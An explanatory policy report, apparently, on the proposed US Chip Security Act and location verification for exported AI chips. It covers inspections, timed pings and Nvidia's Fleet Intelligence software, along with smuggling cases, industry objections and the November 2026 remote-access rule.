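Like a missed ping, an inspection can be inconclusive. BIS rates a check "unverified" if its officer could not complete it, for example because the buyer refused access or the officer could not find the goods. The officer may still have taken a flight and spent several days on the attempt.

The dummy servers in the Super Micro case showed how inspectors can be misled. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works and check the labels for tampering. Inspectors could run a stronger test by switching on some of the servers and having the chips sign a random number, as they would for a ping. A replica could not do this, and the response time would not matter because the inspector would be standing next to the servers.

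Inspectors would not need to test every chip. If a tenth of a company's chips were missing and inspectors picked 30 at random from its inventory, they would have a 96% chance of picking at least one of the missing chips (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only 1% were missing, the chance would be 26%, and inspectors would need to pick about 300 chips to raise it to 95%. An audit of this kind would probably find a warehouse full of fakes but could easily miss someone stealing a few chips at a time.

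BIS could do some of this work without travelling. Inspectors could direct a company's staff around the data centre by live video, though Avellar and Grunewald warn about AI-generated footage. They also describe a cheaper alternative in which BIS picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An owner whose chips were secretly in China would struggle to meet the deadline. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who can spot fake chips, and owners would have to remove working chips from their servers, but the check needs no network connection or secret key.

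#### Company attestations

The accuracy of an attestation depends on the company that makes it. A large American cloud company would have good records of its chips and a lot to lose from a false statement. A new company in South-East Asia might have neither, and the Super Micro indictment alleges that Company-1's executives helped write false records.

Avellar and Grunewald do not rate attestations directly, but they rate the closest method on their list, checking export documents, as low in effectiveness because companies can forge papers and hide who owns them. They rate on-site inspections and pings as high. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, and Grunewald works for IAPS, which first proposed pings for AI chips. The high rating for pings also depends on the chips being installed and connected, because pings cannot locate a shipment that disappears on the way.

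They recommend combining the methods, which the House version of the bill would allow. Pings would run all the time, and a suspicious pattern would lead to a video check or a visit. If a company in Malaysia had 100,000 chips and 98,000 of them regularly answered a nearby server, inspectors could focus on the other 2,000 instead of having to choose from all 100,000.

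## Can the chips now on sale be tracked?

Nvidia's current AI chips can almost certainly support a location check without new hardware. They already contain the secret keys that a check needs, and Nvidia has released software that estimates where its chips are. But nobody has shown publicly that this software works against an owner who is trying to hide a chip.

### What the hardware can already do

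For a timed check, the chip must sign a message with its own key. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can do this because some customers need it for security. A bank that rents chips in someone else's data centre may want proof that they are genuine and run unaltered firmware before it sends them private data. To prove this, the chip signs a report about itself and an outside server checks it, a process called remote attestation. This is one of a group of features called confidential computing, which hide a customer's data from whoever runs the machine. Remote attestation is unrelated to the company attestations in the House bill.

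IAPS concluded in 2024 that developers could soon build a location check for existing chips using only software, and urged chip designers to start experimenting. But variation in how long a chip takes to sign its reply could limit accuracy, because ordinary attestation only has to prove what the chip is and need not take the same time on every run. If signing times varied by 20 ms and the server could not tell how much of the delay came from signing, the distance would be uncertain by 2,000 km (200,000 km/s × 0.02 s ÷ 2), which is far too imprecise for a site near China.

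Supporters of the bill say that a location check already works on Nvidia's H100. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that working prototypes exist, need only a software update and can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) also mentions demonstrations on H100s. It is unclear who built the prototypes, and no detailed test results appear to be public.

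The 50-mile (80 km) figure is probably a typical error in good conditions. To prove that a chip was within 80 km, the server would need a signed reply within 0.8 ms over fibre (2 × 80 ÷ 200,000 seconds), which leaves almost no time for signing. Alpay and Alpay's 44 km result for a rented B200 is better documented, but it did not involve a signed reply.

People with technical experience, as well as campaigners, say current chips are suitable. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former chip designer who was preparing a tracking bill in May 2025, told Reuters that much of the technology was already built into Nvidia's chips. Independent experts Reuters consulted agreed. Tim Fist, a former engineer who co-wrote the CNAS smuggling estimate, said the method could identify the country a chip was in, according to TechSpot.

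Google already tracks the AI chips in its own data centres for security, two people with direct knowledge of its operations told Reuters. This suggests that tracking a large number of chips is practical, at least for a company that runs the data centres and can check that the chips are there. An exporter has to rely on a customer thousands of kilometres away.

### Nvidia's location software

In 2024 Nvidia said that it "cannot track products after they are sold", according to HotHardware's *US Bill Aims To Crack Down On Smuggling NVIDIA's AI Chips*. Nvidia was referring to second-hand Jetson products, which are small computers used in robots and other devices, so the remark is weak evidence about whether it could track data-centre chips.

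By the end of 2025, Nvidia had built location software for its AI chips. It had demonstrated the software privately, according to *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard. Reuters' sources said the software used the chips' confidential computing features and the delay in their communication with Nvidia's servers to indicate which country they were in. It would be an optional update, available first for Blackwell chips, according to The Component Club's *NVIDIA May Be Installing Tracking Chips To Stop Chinese AI Efforts* (2025).

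In its own announcement that December, Nvidia presented the software as an "opt-in" tool to help data centres keep their chips running. It had reason to stress that customers could choose. According to heise online's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling*, China had accused Nvidia that summer of building tracking and remote shutdown functions into its chips, which Nvidia denied.

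Nvidia released the finished product, Fleet Intelligence, to all customers in May 2026. It works as follows:

1. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that contains Nvidia chips.
2. The agent records each chip's power use, temperature, performance, errors and software settings.
3. It sends the data to an online service that Nvidia runs.
4. The customer logs in to a dashboard, which Nvidia says can group servers by physical location and warn of faults.

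The customer and Nvidia's service therefore both receive the data. BIS does not appear to have direct access. Fleet Intelligence is free, and anyone can inspect the agent's source code, according to a summary on daily.dev. Fleet Intelligence uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

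Fleet Intelligence can also use attestation to confirm a chip's identity, but only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. According to Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*, the software can monitor older Hopper chips but cannot attest them. Hopper includes the H100, the chip in the Malaysian smuggling case, and the H200, which BIS now licenses for China. If the H100 prototypes work as supporters say, the limit is in Nvidia's software rather than the hardware, and Nvidia could presumably fix it with an update.

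### What Nvidia reportedly told Foster

Foster, who cosponsors the House version of the Chip Security Act, said in an interview published by *MIT Technology Review* on 12 November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the bill's location requirements. When technical safeguards came up, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had publicly called the requirements "potentially infeasible".

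Foster is the only source for this conversation. He said Nvidia's representatives "never put anything in writing", and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. Foster also wants the bill to pass, and he said he did not ask the representatives why Nvidia was not adopting such tools voluntarily.

His account is still believable, because it fits what Nvidia has said and built. The CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", and Fleet Intelligence had been available for six months when the interview appeared. It is less clear how much Nvidia's representatives conceded. The House text accepts audits and company attestations as well as pings, so a company could truthfully say it was able to comply even if it had no location check, or only one that smugglers could fool.

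In October, *MIT Technology Review* asked Nvidia whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling. Nvidia did not answer directly, but called diversion "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already has from domestic sources. That description is hard to accept unless Epoch AI's central estimate, that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI computing power, is far too high.

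### From optional to compulsory

In November 2026, Nvidia began pressing customers to accept monitoring. Cloud companies in South-East Asia would have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners, according to a report covered in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. A company could decline, but it would give up that status.

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require all "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, unlike giants such as Amazon and Microsoft. The tool would let them "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites to check that its products were still there.

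Three days later, Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee. Nvidia was by then under heavy political pressure over Megaspeed, and Huang could cite the announcement in response. He wrote in his testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that Nvidia had developed Fleet Intelligence to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling", and that he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling". In less than two months, Nvidia had gone from declining to say whether the tool could prevent smuggling to presenting it as designed to do so.

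The new requirement covers neoclouds, the type of company through which some of the largest alleged diversions passed, such as Megaspeed in Singapore. The requirement would not obviously cover a company that buys servers for its own use, as Company-1 in the Super Micro case claimed to do, or a shell company that never claims to run a cloud. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, expects the announcement to especially affect Nvidia's partners with business in Malaysia and Singapore.

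Nvidia does not appear to have said when the requirement starts or what will happen to a company that refuses. Nvidia could presumably stop supplying that company, but this would not affect chips the company already had. The requirement is also Nvidia's own policy, which makes it easier to drop than a law.

Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement. This shows that data centres can run the software at scale, but it is a small share of the chips in use. Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000.

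### Would it catch a dishonest customer?

Fleet Intelligence was optional for its first six months, so smugglers had no reason to install it. Making it compulsory helps, but the agent still runs on a computer that the customer controls. A customer who has sent chips to China has a reason to tamper with the data, unlike one who only wants to know which chips are overheating.

| What a dishonest customer could do | What the dashboard might show | What could expose it |
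|---|---|---|
| Register only the chips it has kept | A complete set of working chips | An independent list of every chip the customer bought |
| Switch off the agent before moving chips | Chips that have stopped reporting | Someone who follows up missing chips |
| Alter the agent so that it sends false data | Normal readings from the declared site | Data that the chip itself has signed |
| Keep a server at the declared site and forward requests to a chip elsewhere | A nearby server and a genuine signature | Timing the chip's signature, not just the server's reply |

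The simplest way to evade tracking is to leave some chips unenrolled. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes a dashboard of machines whose chips the customer has enrolled, so unenrolled chips don't appear on it. If Megaspeed had enrolled only the roughly 86,000 chips that Nvidia found at its sites, all of them could have passed a location check. Someone would have had to compare the dashboard with Megaspeed's purchases to discover that another 50,000 were missing.

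Nvidia could make that comparison for large customers, but less easily for buyers who got their chips through distributors. For those buyers, Commerce could use the register of chips and users that the Chip Security Act would allow it to keep.

The last trick in the table is harder to carry out. A company could keep a server in Singapore but send the chip that belongs in it to Shenzhen. The server could answer timing messages immediately and forward any request for a signature to Shenzhen. If Nvidia measured the delay and checked the signature separately, the chip might pass both tests. But if Nvidia timed the signed reply, the extra delay would show that the chip was not in Singapore. The Reuters report suggests that Nvidia uses both timing and the chip's security features, but Nvidia does not appear to have published how it combines them.

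It is also unclear whether Nvidia has asked outside experts to try to defeat the location check. A convincing test would give them full control of a server and ask them to make a chip in one country appear to be in another. It should include Hopper chips, since Fleet Intelligence cannot attest their identity. Even if the check passed, someone who extracted the key from a chip could still defeat it.

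Bot Mutiny reports that Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require an advanced chip to have a valid licence before it could connect. A smuggler could then no longer hide a working chip just by removing the agent, because the chip would be of little use without the licence. This requirement would be much more intrusive than either version of the Chip Security Act.

### AMD and other chipmakers

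The bill would apply to AMD's advanced AI chips as well as Nvidia's, but AMD does not appear to have announced a location check or said publicly whether its current chips could support one. If they could not, Commerce could accept audits or company attestations instead under the House text. Under Cotton's text, AMD would have 180 days to produce suitable software or find an alternative, such as a tracker fixed to the server.

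Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a method, favoured by some engineers, in which systems regularly contact their neighbours to confirm that they are still together, instead of measuring a chip's distance from a server. Anyone who moved one system would have to move the whole group to avoid detection. This method reveals less about the customer, because the systems never report where they are, and it could catch someone who steals a few servers from a large data centre. It would have done little against the Malaysian scheme, because all 2,400 chips went to China and could have kept confirming that they were together.

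## What are the objections, and how do supporters answer them?

Most of the organised opposition to the Chip Security Act comes from the technology industry, which argues that compulsory tracking is unproven, would make chips less secure and would reduce American companies' sales. Most of these arguments are stronger against the text Warren cosponsored than against the House's June 2026 amendment, which lets the Commerce Department accept inspections and company attestations. Other critics dislike that flexibility and think the bill is too weak.

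Industry can no longer easily argue that chips are not being smuggled. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used to say that there was no evidence of diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

### Is the technology ready?

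The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, came out against the bill on 3 March 2026. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the association's president, John Neuffer, rejected "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms".

That description fits the text Warren cosponsored reasonably well, although a tracker fixed to the server could also count, not just a mechanism on the chip. It fits the House version less well, because Commerce could accept audits and attestations under that version.

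The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that Nvidia itself has called software-based location checks feasible. In a publication titled *The Chip Security Act*, the group also criticizes technology trade associations for demanding that the methods first be "validated at a global deployment scale". It argues that nobody can meet that condition while the same associations oppose deployment.

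The complaint is fair, but scale is less of a concern now that Fleet Intelligence is in wide use. The main gap in the evidence is the lack of a public test against an owner who is trying to cheat, and such a test would not need a global deployment. The trade associations wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, to lead a technical review before Congress required anything. A review could probably fit into the year that the House text allows, but Cotton's 180 days would be very tight.

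Another reply comes from GeoComply, which sells location technology and could gain business from the bill, and the American Security Fund, an advocacy group. In GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), they point out that the Treasury's sanctions office already recommends that online financial companies use location data to avoid serving people in sanctioned countries. They argue that if location checks can support financial sanctions, such checks can support chip controls too.

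The comparison leaves out that a bank can refuse to serve a customer who hides their location, which gives the customer a reason to cooperate. A chip keeps working whether or not it answers the landmark server, so Commerce or Nvidia would have to penalize the owner afterwards, for example by stopping further sales. GeoComply also calls the chip's secret key "unextractable", but a well-equipped laboratory might extract it.

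Some data centres have no connection to the internet, usually for security. The trade associations argue that these "air-gapped" sites could not comply. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers that these sites could use on-site audits or certifications by an American company. That answer works only for the House version, because Cotton's text does not list audits as an alternative. Under his text, the operator of an air-gapped site would need a device on the equipment that could establish its location without a network, perhaps a sealed tracker that an inspector reads.

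### Would tracking make chips less secure?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington non-profit that works closely with technology companies, argues that a tracking function could give attackers a way into the chip. American companies sell the same chips at home and abroad, so a flaw in the function could also affect chips used by the US military or in critical infrastructure. Attackers might use the flaw to locate or disrupt those chips. Older chips could keep the flaw long after engineers had fixed it in newer ones.

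The June amendment does not require tracking on chips inside the United States, but Nvidia would probably write one version of its firmware for all customers, which would put the tracking code in American data centres too. Nvidia could reduce the risk by leaving the function switched off unless a customer abroad needed it.

#### The kill switch

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law also claims that manufacturers would in effect install a kill switch. This overstates Cotton's text, which requires only a study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips, unless Commerce finds such a method appropriate.

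The worry has some basis, though, because researchers have proposed similar controls. In January 2024 the think tank RAND described a chip that would do only a limited amount of computing before its owner had to renew a licence, and another that could connect only to an approved set of chips. Under Cotton's text, the Commerce Department could study either idea and then make it compulsory.

Supporters also overstate their case. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund writes that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. *Action Alert* (2026), from FDD Action, the advocacy affiliate of a think tank that is hawkish on China, describes a clause ensuring that the mechanisms do not affect how chips function. But that clause is only in the House text, and it does not ban backdoors, kill switches or spyware. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic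 and International Studies, a Washington think tank, likewise describes a draft as "prohibiting" features that disable a chip without due process.

Congress could settle this by adding one sentence prohibiting Commerce from requiring a kill switch under the act. Neither Cotton's text nor the June amendment contains such a prohibition.

#### The Clipper chip

Opponents often compare the bill to the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993. The chip encrypted phone calls and data but gave law enforcement a built-in way to read them. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an AT&T researcher found a serious flaw a year later that let unauthorised people in through this backdoor, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

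The researcher, Matt Blaze, had actually found a way for users to keep the government out. Clipper attached a block of data to each conversation so that an agency could recover the key, and a 16-bit checksum was supposed to prove that the block was genuine. There are only 65,536 possible checksums, so a user could try random blocks until one passed, and then hold a conversation that the government could not read.

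The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is right that a location check differs from Clipper, since it would not give anyone access to the data on a chip. But Blaze's result is a warning for supporters, because the people Clipper was meant to expose had the device in their hands and could cheat it easily. A smuggler with a server full of Nvidia chips would be in a similar position.

#### What does a signed reply add?

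Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Nvidia has a commercial reason to resist, because it sells the chips and would have to support the tracking. It also distinguishes hardware backdoors from software that the user controls, which could include software that sends a location ping.

The server's message in a timed check can have a fixed length and contain no commands, which leaves an attacker little to work with. Data-centre chips already support functions that expose more:

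| Function | What leaves the data centre | How an attacker might misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware updates | Almost nothing | Forge an update and take control of the chip |
| Remote attestation | The chip's identity and details of its firmware | Find chips with outdated firmware |
| Fleet Intelligence | Power use, temperature, performance, errors and settings | Work out when a company is training a model, or exploit a flaw in the agent |
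| Timed location check | A signature, and the time the reply took | Learn roughly where the chip is, or exploit a flaw in the software that replies |

A signed reply would therefore add little risk for a company that already uses Fleet Intelligence. It would add more at a site that deliberately blocks outside messages, such as a defence ministry's data centre, because the operator would have to open a path through its firewall. The House version would let Commerce accept an audit at such a site instead.

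The check would not noticeably slow the chip either. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns of extra components, power use and processing, and new security hardware could require these. But a chip that answered 20 messages an hour and spent 50 milliseconds on each would use one second an hour, or about 0.03% of its time.

Supporters' best answer to the security objection weakens their case on smuggling. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund promises that the software would be "controlled by the chip's owner". But a smuggler also owns the chip, at least for a while, and could turn the software off.

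### Would buyers turn to Chinese chips?

Industry groups also fear that foreign customers would trust American chips less. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents 80 technology companies, including chipmakers and cloud providers, raised this concern with Warren's committee on 11 June 2026. In *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, Flynn (2026) argued that a mandate would create "the impression of deepening U.S. government control" over American AI technology. His objection is mainly about what buyers would believe, since he called allies' existing worries about American technology "unfounded" and accepted that companies can have valid commercial reasons to verify location.

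He cited the European Union, which was considering a proposal to assess whether it relies too much on foreign cloud services, partly because Europeans fear an American "kill switch". That fear exists without the bill, since an American cloud company can already stop serving a European customer, and a location check would not make this easier. But this may not reassure a buyer who hears that Washington requires tracking and is also studying how to modify stolen chips. Flynn's objection is therefore stronger against Cotton's text, which requires that study, than against the June amendment, which does not single out such methods.

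The sales argument has persuaded some people outside the trade associations. In a November 2026 column, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued that Congress should keep chip measures out of the defence bill to avoid harming the industry.

But six other companies told congressional leaders in a June 2026 letter that tracking would increase sales and speed up export approvals, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes the same case as Cotton, and adds that restricting sales to whole regions, instead of tracking chips, would push buyers towards Chinese suppliers.

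The promised sales are a political forecast, because no version of the bill makes the government loosen its controls in return.

The size of the risk also depends on what else buyers could get. FDD Action quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, as saying that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts Huawei's output at only 200,000 AI chips a year, against an estimated Chinese demand of 1.8 million for Nvidia's H20 alone. US officials were using the 200,000 estimate in mid-2025, and Huawei's production has probably grown since then. If Chinese supply is still anywhere near that tight, few buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf could switch soon. That would weaken both the industry's warning about tracking and the campaigners' own warning that broad restrictions would send customers to Huawei.

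No one seems to have measured how many sales chipmakers would lose because of tracking. Nvidia's new rule for neoclouds may provide the first real evidence. The industry's fear will look exaggerated if cloud companies in South-East Asia accept Fleet Intelligence and keep ordering, but if many of them stop buying from Nvidia, Flynn will have a much better case.

#### China's questions about the H20

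China has already reacted to the idea of tracking. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that it would resume H20 sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 and hand over supporting documents. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature.

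Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and published its "No backdoors" statement a few days later. The regulator does not appear to have published evidence of a backdoor in the H20, but Chinese authorities still discouraged companies from buying the chip. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the same regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

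These events partly support the industry's argument. The Chip Security Act was then only a two-month-old bill with three Senate cosponsors, but it still gave Beijing something to cite. A law would give Beijing more to cite, especially because both versions of the bill would apply to chips that BIS licenses for China.

But China also wants its companies to use domestic chips, which gives its government a reason to raise doubts about Nvidia whether or not they are justified. Despite its concerns, the government approved H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026. Smugglers also kept finding Chinese buyers for restricted chips, so many companies there evidently want the hardware enough to accept the alleged risk. China's reaction is therefore weak evidence of how a buyer in Norway or Malaysia would respond.

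### Who would hold the location records?

Location records would show where a company's data centres are and roughly how many chips each one has, but not what the chips are computing. Even so, a cloud company might not want rivals to see the records, and a government might not want other countries to see where its military runs AI.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that companies would hold the data and would notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It adds that the bill "does not permit government surveillance".

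The first part describes how the system might normally work, but the second goes too far, because both versions of the Chip Security Act let Commerce keep a register of chips and demand the information for it. Neither version requires or rules out a live feed to the government.

Cotton's text has one instruction on privacy, that Commerce "shall prioritize confidentiality". The instruction applies to the secondary requirements that Commerce might add later, but not to the first round of location checks.

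A central register would also be an attractive target for spies. In 2023, hackers based in China broke into the email account of Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary. Commerce could limit the damage from a similar breach by leaving routine records with chip companies and collecting details only for chips that fail a check, but it would then know less about who has which chips.

#### Privacy laws abroad

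The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, covers information about identifiable people. It would not usually cover a chip's serial number or a data centre's address unless the record also named someone, such as the employee responsible for the site.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, is more relevant because it also covers non-personal data. It requires cloud companies to prevent foreign governments from getting such data held in the EU if handing it over would conflict with EU or national law. The Act could support a German cloud company that refused to reveal the location of chips it runs for the German armed forces, but it is not a general ban on sending chip inventories to the US government.

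China's rules are stricter. Its Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign law-enforcement agencies without official approval, so ByteDance might need Beijing's permission to give BIS an inventory of its H200s. A ping might avoid some of the problem, because a server outside China would measure the delay and create the location record. Chinese regulators could still object or block the server's messages.

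The June amendment at least directs Commerce to consider foreign privacy and data localisation laws when it writes its rule. Cotton's text does not mention them. Commerce could deal with some conflicts by accepting an audit or an attestation, but a law that stops a company from sharing its inventory could interfere with those too.

### How much would it cost?

The Semiconductor Industry Association calls the proposed security features "complex, costly, and unproven". The association is probably wrong about the cost of pings. At the upper estimate for landmark servers, tracking a million chips would cost $12.50 per chip each year.

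The larger cost would be staff time. Data centres would have to keep inventories, host auditors and explain missing replies. Exporters might also wait longer for licences while BIS checked their arrangements. The Congressional Budget Office expects the information Commerce could demand to be "readily available" to the companies that have it, so answering requests should cost them little.

This burden would probably be greatest for small companies. Microsoft already employs people to keep track of its equipment, while a new cloud company might have to hire them and satisfy stricter checks. The burden would be partly deliberate, because the risk of diversion is higher at new companies with little history.

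### Would more inspectors work better?

Opponents of the bill generally say they support enforcement and want Congress to pay for more of it. Flynn backed a proposed $215 million increase in BIS's budget for fiscal year 2027, which he said was a 90% rise. He also argued that Congress should give BIS direction and resources instead of writing technical rules into law, because the technology may change faster than the statute.

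The proposed increase is large compared with the cost of the bill. If BIS spent all of the increase on staff, it could pay for almost 900 people, based on the Congressional Budget Office's figure for a BIS salary, while the House committee's version of the bill would need ten.

More inspectors would clearly help, but they would also benefit from knowing where to go. A visit can also end without an answer, as Nvidia found with Megaspeed. Mollman reports that Huang told the Senate Nvidia had stopped selling to the company partly because "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes". With pings, inspectors might at least have known which chips to ask about.

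Flynn's point about putting technical rules in statute is weaker against this bill than against one that requires a particular method, because both versions of the bill let Commerce choose the method.

### Does tracking matter if China can buy H200s?

The H200 decision is awkward for supporters, because the US would be policing the smuggling of chips to China while licensing hundreds of thousands for sale there. GeoComply says tracking would still be useful because China's military and state-owned companies cannot buy the H200, and the US does not allow anyone in China to buy the newer, more powerful Blackwell chips. It expects smugglers to concentrate on Blackwell chips.

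This is persuasive, but an H200 in Shanghai may now be legal, so officials would need the chip's identity as well as its location to check it against the licence. They could get the identity from a signed reply, but not from an attestation that reports only the total number of chips.

### Is the bill too weak?

Some people who want the bill to pass think it requires too little. In a November 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI risk, Rehman criticises the text that the House committee approved in March. Rehman says they have no legal experience. They fear that AI could soon threaten human survival and want a treaty to pause its development, so a delay of a year or more looks much worse to them than it would to most members of Congress.

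Besides the deadlines, Rehman objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits but not surprise ones. Rehman argues that inspectors should come at random or at very short notice, as they can at nuclear sites, so that a company can't move anything incriminating before they arrive.

The nuclear comparison needs adjusting because a chip smuggler usually has to hide missing equipment. With a few weeks' warning, the smuggler could fill the empty racks with borrowed servers or dummies, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did. Surprise visits would make that harder. If inspectors had a one-in-twelve chance of visiting in any month, a site that stayed empty for six months would have about a 41% chance of a visit in that time (1 − (11/12)⁶).

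A single inspection after delivery would be even weaker. According to GeoComply's account of the disputed report about DeepSeek's smuggled Blackwell chips, people installed the chips in data centres outside China, then dismantled and shipped them after they had passed inspection by server makers. If the report is accurate, the smugglers planned around the kind of check that a lenient Commerce Department might accept.

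The House text does not prohibit surprise audits, and Commerce can act before the deadlines. Rehman accepts the point about deadlines and asks readers to press Commerce to move faster. Rehman also wants the register of chips and their users to be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future AI treaty. A compulsory register would worsen the privacy problem, since the government would have to collect the records that companies and foreign governments worry about.

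The more serious weakness is that the June amendment would guarantee little even if Commerce met every deadline. Commerce could accept periodic attestations from a foreign cloud company it considered reliable, leave out the duty to report failed checks, and keep no register, as long as it judged that this amounted to "reliable verification".

Supporters have not fully answered this objection, partly because they describe the bill differently to different audiences. FDD Action told members of Congress that the House bill would require location verification mechanisms on advanced chips before export. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund reassures data-centre operators that they could use audits or certifications instead. A chip covered only by a company's certification may have no location mechanism.

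Congress could keep most of the flexibility and still set a minimum. For example, it could let Commerce accept attestations from established cloud companies but require signed location checks and surprise audits for new companies in countries with a record of diversion. That would answer much of the criticism that the bill is too weak, while leaving air-gapped sites and low-risk buyers other ways to comply.

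## What would the Act leave unaddressed?

A location check can show that an exported chip has gone missing, but it cannot stop a Chinese company from renting chips in another country, buying them under licence, using the ones it already has or switching to Chinese-made chips. Renting was probably the largest foreign source of computing power for Chinese AI companies in 2026, though BIS began to restrict it in November.

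### Renting chips abroad

An exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to that company's data centre in Malaysia. The requirement dates from November 2023, and BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it still applied, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits*. But a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent them to the Chinese company over the internet.

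This kind of remote access was mostly legal until November 2026. *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, explains that US export rules governed the movement of goods, and renting a chip does not move it. A customer could still break the law by renting while on the Entity List or by hiding its identity behind a shell company.

Neither a ping nor an audit would find anything wrong, because the rented chip would be in Malaysia, where it was supposed to be.

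Chinese companies are using about 1 million H100-equivalents this way in 2026 and will have 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that cites the *South China Morning Post*. The 2026 figure is higher than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

Known deals make it plausible. The first two in the table come from *华为芯片接连突破，国产模型四处找货* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu that relays Western press reports. The third comes from AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* report on Nscale, a British cloud company.

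| Customer | Cloud company | Place | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Oracle | South-East Asia | About 100,000 advanced AI chips, for about $7 billion over five years |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud | Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s (planned) |
| Tencent | Nscale | Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s, a newer Blackwell product |

If all these chips were as fast as the B200, they would equal about 320,000 H100s by BIS's performance scores. That is roughly a third of the 2026 estimate from three deals, one of which was still only planned when it was reported.

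Rented chips also seem to have helped train at least one leading Chinese model. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of using a cluster of GB300s in Thailand to train its models. Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, had come close to the best American models in several tests, according to Caijing. The next month BIS began mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

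### What the November rule changes

The result was BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. It is an "interim final rule", so it applies while the public comments on it. It has two parts that bear on remote access:

- **Data centres anywhere outside the United States.** A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS decides case by case, so this is not a ban.
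- **Five countries.** A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files reports on the shipments.

"Significant" means a total processing performance of more than 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule. That is about 760 H200s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800) or 333 B200s (12,000,000 ÷ 36,000). Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to split a large order between several buildings. Tencent's 6,000 chips in Indonesia would be far above the limit.

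The rule has already disrupted the market. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled in the rule's first two weeks, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. It had earlier told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to Udinmwen's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (2026). A cloud company could meet that condition and still rent almost half its capacity to Chinese customers.

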